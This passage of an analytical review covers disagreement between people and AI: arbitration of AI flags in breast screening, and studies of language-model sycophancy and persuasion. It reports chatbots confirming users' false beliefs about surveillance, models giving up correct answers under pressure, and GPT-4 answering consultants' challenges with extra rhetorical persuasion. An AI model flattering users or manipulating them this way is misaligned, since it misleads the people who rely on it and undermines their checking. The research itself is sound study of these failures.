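| Scotland (GEMINI) | 1,345 | 4.1% | 11 | 8 |
| Sweden (ScreenTrustCAD) | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 10 |
| Germany (Lehnen and colleagues) | 861 | 17.3% | 10 | 12 |

The German panel recalled about four times as large a share of the women but found only slightly more cancers per flag. This comparison is rough because the three programmes used different software and cut-offs, but it suggests that panels that recall more of the women flagged only by AI soon start recalling women in whom further tests find nothing.

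The Swedish panel may have had more room to improve its decisions on scans that the AI had not flagged. It recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged, and 18 of them (2.9%) had cancer. Skipping all those recalls would have missed the 18 cancers, but a panel could ask for stronger evidence before recalling a woman whom the AI had not flagged.

The harm panels do when they dismiss a correct AI flag also depends on the kind of cancer. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a hormone-sensitive type with a low rate of cell growth, while four of the 13 cancers the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, classed as high-risk 215 of the 231 cancers that only the human-AI pair found. So it remains unclear how great that harm is.

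### Fewer, stronger alerts

People may take an AI's flags more seriously when there are fewer of them. The AI system in Aberdeen flagged 14.6% of the scans it read. The "safety net" in the German nationwide study by Eisemann and colleagues flagged only 1.5%, and radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw. An accepted alert went to a conference of at least the two readers and a head radiologist. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer.

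Some of these cancers would have been found anyway, because the other radiologist may have flagged the same scan. Overall, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalls did not increase. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups.

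A suitable cut-off is hard to set in advance. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software in the background at two London services, with cut-offs based on older scans, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers raised the cut-offs, which reduced the software's rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the software's flags had counted, the arbitrators would have had far more work than planned.

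### What the arbitrators know

If panels dismiss correct flags because they distrust machines, hiding the source of the flags should help. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in Strasbourg. Four radiologists gave second readings on 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The study randomized whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which. Marks from the AI and from radiologists looked the same on the scan.

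Second readers corrected the AI's mistakes in 19.1% of readings when they knew the first opinion came from the AI, and in 13.6% when they did not. When the first opinion was wrong, they were about twice as likely to overturn it if it came from the AI. These second readers treated the AI's work as something to check, although misleading AI suggestions can mislead single readers. Most of the benefit came from catching false alarms. The final decisions were still less accurate after an AI's first reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

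The second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from radiologists. They knew the source in seven of those cases but not in the other six. The numbers are small, but hiding the source doesn't seem to have stopped readers from dismissing correct flags. This is evidence against distrust of the AI as the main explanation, and it suggests that some of the cancers an AI finds look unconvincing to people regardless of who marks them.

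At four of the five services in Kelly and colleagues' study, the human second reader could see the first reader's decision and may sometimes have gone along with it. An AI that reads the scan independently can't do that. Part of the rise in arbitration may therefore come from disagreements that used to go unrecorded, rather than from mistakes by the AI.

Earlier scans are the arbitrators' main advantage over the software. Reviewers in Aberdeen cited the lack of any notable change since the last mammogram for 53.6% of the flags they dismissed. This is usually a good reason, but it may sometimes mislead. In London, 75% of the women with cancer whose AI flags the panels dismissed had earlier scans, compared with about half of all women in the AI arrangement's arbitrations. This is only weak evidence, because women with earlier scans may differ in other ways. Google's system did not use earlier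 scans, and over half the London readers who answered a survey thought it unreliable for women who had them. Software that compared the current and earlier scans would remove the arbitrators' most common reason for dismissing its flags.

Sossavi and colleagues gave their readers no earlier scans, and nearly two in five of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. The direction of their results is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

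### Where the truth never comes out

Even in screening, some of the panel's decisions are harder to check than others, because a woman whom the panel clears usually has no further tests. A cancer that appears later may not have been visible on the original scan. Radiologists who re-examined the scans for the 46 interval cancers mentioned above judged that 19 of the cancers had left no sign.

Judgments are even harder to check in other fields. Courts never learn how the defendants they jailed would have behaved if released, and when moderators disagree about whether a comment is offensive, there may be no later event to show who was right.

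In such fields an organisation would see arbitration remove many apparent false alarms, but couldn't tell how many of those alarms were correct. The rates from breast screening depend on the rarity of cancer, the software and its cut-off, so they don't apply to other fields. Arbitrators in any field will struggle to confirm something they can't see for themselves, so the same mechanism probably operates elsewhere.

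### A trial of arbitration

Existing randomised evidence compares whole screening workflows. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious spots for them. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. That difference could be chance, but HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, at the same rate of false alarms. The trial did not compare ways of settling disagreements, so its results can't show which works best.

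A programme would have to randomise the disagreements themselves to find that out. Whenever the AI alone flagged a scan, the case would be randomly assigned either to the usual panel or straight to an extra test, such as an ultrasound. Results from the second group would show how many cancers are among the flags that panels dismiss. A third group could go to a panel that sees every mark in the same format without its source, though the Strasbourg results suggest that this alone would not lead panels to accept many more correct flags.

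Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the usual panel finds cancer in 1% of AI-only flags, as in Sweden, and the extra test finds it in 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 7,700 AI-only flags in each of its two groups. It would have to screen about 450,000 women to get that many at the Swedish rate.

Britain has a trial of that size under way. EDITH began recruiting in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It tests whether AI can replace one of the two readers (The New Statesman, *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*, 2026), so it will produce many of the disagreements needed for a trial of arbitration.

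Researchers would need to count needless recalls as well as cancers found, and follow every woman until her next screening. If sending women flagged by AI straight to an ultrasound found more slow-growing cancers without reducing interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), some women might be having treatment they never needed.

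## Does discussion bring the two sides closer to the truth?

When radiologists send a disputed scan to arbitration, nobody argues with the software, but a doctor who consults a language model can argue with it, and either may change their answer. In the agreement theorems, ideal reasoners change their answers only because of evidence. Real people and models also do so because the other side insists or sounds sure, so they may agree on a worse answer than one of them started with.

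Two rates determine whether a discussion makes a party more accurate. The correction rate, c, is the share of its wrong first answers that it puts right. The abandonment rate, k, is the share of its right first answers that it gives up. If the party starts out right with probability a, its accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) applies this formula to language models that a user has challenged, but it also works for people. Discussion helps when a is below c/(c + k), where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that get corrected, and k is the share of right answers that get abandoned. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 of 100 patients. If she corrects half of her 20 mistakes and abandons one in eight of her 80 right answers, she gains 10 and loses 10, so she is still right about 80. The more often a party is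 right at first, the fewer right answers it can abandon before discussion makes it less accurate.

### Why models give way

A language model may change its answer for a reason unrelated to the case. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, warn that this can encourage sycophancy. If raters can't tell which of two medical answers is right, the one that matches their own opinion will probably look better, and many such choices teach the model to agree with people. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an earlier study that found sycophancy across commercial assistants and traced it partly to these preferences. Developers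 now also use training data generated from written rules, but human ratings remain central.

*SPINE* (2026), a test that keeps pressuring a model over many turns, suggests a gap in this training. Models resisted requests to endorse something unethical better than they resisted false claims of fact. The paper attributes this to developers penalising models for endorsing stereotypes, with no comparable training in holding on to a correct fact while a user keeps denying it. The models' knowledge of the correct position was also less reliable on the factual questions, which may partly explain the difference.

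### How often models abandon a right answer

Measured rates of models changing their answers when challenged vary widely. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" When users asserted something false, the models turned between 13% and 27.5% of their right judgments into wrong ones, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 18%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that a small Qwen model gave up 42% of its right answers and a small Llama model gave up 43%.

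The table adds the correction rate where researchers measured it. The last column, c/(c + k), is the accuracy above which objections do more harm than good.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model, four kinds of pressure | 41.8% | 12.5% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, short replies (Lee) | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B, long replies (Lee) | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% |
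| OLMo-2 7B, long replies (Lee) | 19.7% | 33.7% | 63% |

Lee asked Qwen3-4B 1,000 multiple-choice questions, told it each time that its answer didn't seem right, and let it write up to 96 or up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) before answering again. Its first answers were right 66% of the time. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the 96-token limit, which could be chance, and rose by 5.7 points with the 1,024-token limit. The higher limit mainly helped the model find its own mistakes. *Not One Belief* reports that challenges that give no reasons lead models to abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. Low token limits may explain some findings of that kind.

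The wording of a model's reply is a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only about a fifth of its correct answers.

Lee's models are much smaller than the ones most people use. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contained a question, an answer and one line from a user who objected. A matching replay without that line let Huang and Zhang subtract the answer changes that would have happened anyway.

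When a user fairly confidently stated the opposite answer to an arithmetic problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Sonnet usually corrected itself by working the problem out again. Under four of the six polite objections, 70% to 91% of its replies contained written calculations, compared with 15% when nobody objected. Haiku mostly gave up right answers without any visible calculation. Counting only how often each model switched would not have shown this difference.

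How the user objects also affects how often a model switches its answer. On 240 short moral stories, GPT-5-mini's switching rate rose by 38 points when the user stated an opposing opinion, but by only 5 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Haiku 4.5's rate rose by 13 points after an opposing opinion and 22 after mild questioning. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that keeps its answer after "Are you sure?" will also keep it after "I think it's benign". Both kinds of objection had effects nearly 40 points larger on stories where the model's own answers varied from one run to the next. Doctors are probably most likely to dispute cases of this kind.

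In most of these tests, researchers object to right and wrong answers alike. A competent doctor is more selective, but can still make a model worse if it gives up right answers too easily. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients, and the doctor objects to 5 of its 10 wrong answers and 5 of its 90 right ones. Only half of the disputed answers are right, so a is 0.5 rather than 0.9. At the long-reply rates of Qwen3-4B, the model would on average correct about two of the five errors and abandon less than one right answer. At the rates of the small Qwen model, it would correct less than one error and abandon two right answers.

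### When a chatbot confirms a false belief

If a model agrees with a mistaken user from the start, there is no disagreement to notice. Sharma and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's view of reality.

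They found severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one group of cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. The chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". The AI rarely invented claims outright. More often, users asked for confirmation, got it and built larger theories on it. Few tested their beliefs against anything else.

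In 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief. Sharma and colleagues looked for these signs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the figure is not a share of the severe cases. It is probably too low, because people who act on what a chatbot tells them may never return to mention it. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severe potential would mean about 76,000 cases.

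The rating model had only the transcript, so it couldn't check whether a colleague was really spying on the user. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, but the scale has only four steps, so a rating could meet that standard and still confuse a severe case with a moderate one. The counts are therefore rough, although the pattern of escalating confirmation is easier to recognise than its exact severity.

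Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher. A developer who trained a chatbot on such approval could make distortion worse while satisfaction scores improved.

### When the model does the persuading

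People also change their answers under persuasion. In one large experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders with an incentive to succeed each tried to steer people towards particular answers in an online quiz. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and people's accuracy rose or fell accordingly.

When a person challenges a model's answer, the model may respond with more persuasion. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* studied this among Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when consultants challenged GPT-4's analysis, it added appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes it flooding them with data and analyses they had not requested. Stackpole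 says there were 244 consultants, while Ferrazzi and Smith say 72 in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. The smaller number may cover only those who tried to check the output.

Hila Lifshitz, a co-author quoted by MIT Sloan, goes too far when she concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". As the education writer Stephen Downes points out, the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and the task may not have had a correct answer. Anyone defending a sound analysis would also answer a challenge with further arguments. To show that the persuasion did harm, researchers would need to ask questions with known answers and count the consultants who dropped a correct objection.

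Lifshitz attributes both this behaviour and sycophancy, which looks like its opposite, to a design aimed at adoption, in which the system affirms users at first and persuades them harder when they resist. This added persuasion also makes checking less reliable. Even without it, people who researched GPT-4's answers online grew more confident in the wrong ones.

### One adviser, a debate or a group

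Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions with known answers and recorded what people believed beforehand. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten areas of science and technology. In the area of supersonic aircraft, for example, participants first said whether humans had ever built planes that could reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used this answer to classify each person's prior belief as correct or mistaken. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them.

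Some participants then questioned a single adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to argue for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true. Others read a three-round debate in which two copies of the same model argued for opposite statements. Afterward, everyone answered again.

| | Single adviser (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after, everyone | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
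| Right before and after, sound prior belief | 60% → 58% | 62% → 70% |
| Right before and after, mistaken prior belief | 38% → 34% | 20% → 44% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

People who talked to the single adviser often switched answers, but about as often to the wrong answer as to the right one, and they still became much more confident. The adviser argued for each side in separate sessions, so an adviser that was usually right would have led more people to the right answer, but the result shows that people couldn't tell when the adviser was wrong.

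The debate's overall gain was statistically significant, though the gains within each belief group were not. Part of the gain may come from the low starting point of people with a mistaken prior belief, who began at 20% accuracy and would have reached 50% by guessing blindly. But blind guessers give up right answers at the same rate as they correct wrong ones. The debate readers corrected wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they gave up right ones, which suggests that they learned something from reading the other side's case.

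Discussing a debate after reading it did not clearly improve accuracy. In another experiment, small groups spent 3 to 10 minutes discussing the debate they had just read, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues also sorted participants into artificial groups of three and counted votes. The majority's accuracy rose 19.5 points, from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it, while the same people's individual accuracy rose 13 points. Voting therefore added to the benefit of the debate without any conversation.

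AI judges had less to gain from discussion, and pressure to agree could make them less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority switched their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. This resembles the "agreement trap" in the Disagreement Resolution protocol. Panels of seven judges with different models and assigned personalities improved from 58% to 64% when they deliberated without having to agree. The study can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personalities.

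Each of these debates had one true side and one false side. That helps in a test, but a doctor and an AI may both be wrong, and then a debate between them can only help the listener choose between two wrong answers. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

### Partners who are unsure about different things

Two partners can gain from talking if one tends to be right where the other is unsure. Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, turn this idea into a number that they can calculate from the partners' first answers. They sort the questions by how confident the better partner was. Wherever the weaker partner was right more often at a given level of confidence, they count the improvement from taking the weaker partner's answers:

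potential gain = Σ (share of questions at that level) × max(0, weaker partner's accuracy − better partner's accuracy).

Sheffer and colleagues tested this with 30 medical students, who each discussed questions about childhood illness with GPT-4 Turbo. The model was the better partner in 26 of the 30 pairs. The better partner had low confidence on 106 of the 561 questions and got only 24.5% of those right, while the weaker partner got 67.0% of the same questions right. Using the weaker partner's answers on those questions would therefore raise the better partner's overall accuracy by 8.0 percentage points (106/561 × 42.5).

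The table compares this potential with the results of the discussions. In the second row, the AI models Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed other medical questions in pairs.

| | Potential gain | Better partner | Weaker partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.0 points | 76.8% → 82.7% | 52.6% → 81.5% |
| Two AI models | 0.0 points | 80.3% → 77.7% | 71.9% → 78.0% |

The AI pairs mostly moved towards each other, so the weaker model improved while the stronger one got worse. Groups of three students improved from 75.4% to 85.2%, while students who answered the same questions twice without talking stayed at about 77%.

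Much of the students' gain with GPT-4 Turbo may come from copying, since their accuracy also rose, from 76.7% to 90.8%, on questions where they saw its answer but didn't discuss it. The improvement in the model's own answers is more interesting, because in most pairs the student was the weaker of the two overall. In one conversation the model was wrong and unsure, and the student supplied a rule about prescribing to children that led it to the right answer. In another, the model was wrong but completely confident, and a student who had been right gave way to it and became more confident.

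The students chose which questions to discuss, so the gains might not carry over to questions they didn't choose. The measure is also better at distinguishing between kinds of group than at predicting how a particular pair will do. Across 56 groups, it reduced the squared prediction error by only 9%. Hospitals could use it to decide which kinds of partner to pair, but it would be of little use for predicting how much one doctor will gain from one program.

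### An explanation that made decisions worse

Explaining an algorithm's ratings to job counsellors was counterproductive in a field experiment at a European public employment service, even though partners might be expected to benefit from learning what the other knows. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gave 156 counsellors an algorithm that rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. The counsellors could keep or change the rating. Those at three job centres saw only the rating and a risk score, while those at three others also saw six facts about the person that had influenced the rating.

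The counsellors tended to think that a college education lowered the risk, whereas the algorithm's high ratings were more common among graduates. In the 5,728 cases that the algorithm rated high-risk, accuracy was about 3.5 points lower when explanations were shown. It was a further 10.4 points lower when college education was among the facts shown. Most of this extra loss came from cases where counsellors changed the rating. Those who changed it after seeing the conflict were less confident in their decision, and those who kept it were more confident.

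Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the one fact they and the algorithm disagreed about, and away from everything else about the person. The explanation didn't include a reason why graduates in this service might be at higher risk, and the counsellors couldn't ask for one. They also never learned which of their earlier decisions had been right. Because the study had only six centres, some of the difference could be due to the centres rather than the explanations. Wan and colleagues also inferred the counsellors' beliefs from changes in their ratings rather than by asking them. Still, the result suggests that a list of reasons may not settle a disagreement, especially if it highlights the reason the reader is least likely to accept.

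### Groups with AI members

Agreement can grow in a group without anyone getting closer to the truth. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, players in random pairs wrote descriptions, then saw their partner's description and how similar the two were. The researchers varied the share of AI agents, which ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and measured how similar the final descriptions were.

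| Share of AI agents | Agreement compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

When a group had only a few agents, they adapted to the people and helped the group settle on a description. With a larger share of agents, neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents made up 75% of the group, the group agreed again, but it described the shape as the agents did, by listing triangles and squares. People had compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit. Such comparisons fell from 80% of descriptions in groups with few agents to 5% in the groups with 75% agents.

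The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. People at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AI, then adopted it as more of the group used it. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell, but the agents' influence on the ideas the group still agreed on more than doubled.

The game shows why a hospital shouldn't count several copies of one model as separate opinions. If three copies on a panel start with the same wrong answer and keep giving it, the doctors may adopt it simply because most of the panel seems to agree. The game has no right answer, so it can't show whether agents make groups more or less accurate.

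### Telling learning from persuasion

The better results came from exchanges that added new arguments, calculations or facts. Debate readers saw the case against each answer, Sonnet 4.6 redid its calculations, and some students supplied facts that GPT-4 Turbo lacked. A clinic could have the doctor and the model each answer before discussing the case, then ask the model to argue for both answers and let it reply in full to any objection. None of these experiments tested that combination. When both sides have already heard all the arguments, a vote may be as accurate as further discussion, and it takes less time.

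To find out whether its staff are learning from a model or merely being persuaded, a clinic can check whether they switch to right answers more often than to wrong ones. It would take old cases with known outcomes and have the model argue for the right answer in a random half and, with the same effort, for a wrong answer in the other half. It would then count how often doctors who had first given the opposite answer switched to the model's. If they switched to right and wrong answers equally often, the model would be persuading them without teaching them anything.

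Doctors may stick to right answers simply because they know them better, so a comparison group should see the model's answer without any arguments. The arguments help only if they widen the gap between the two rates, which were about 34% and 20% in the earlier experiments on AI advice. A clinic would need about 160 disagreements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and considerably more to show that arguments had widened it.

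The same test works on the model if doctors object to a random mix of its right and wrong answers. It would also help to ask doctors a related question some weeks later, without the model. Carro and colleagues did something similar, but asked a different question on the same topic immediately after the debate. Accuracy was 58%, compared with 51% on the question asked before the debate, but the sample was too small to distinguish 58% from guessing.
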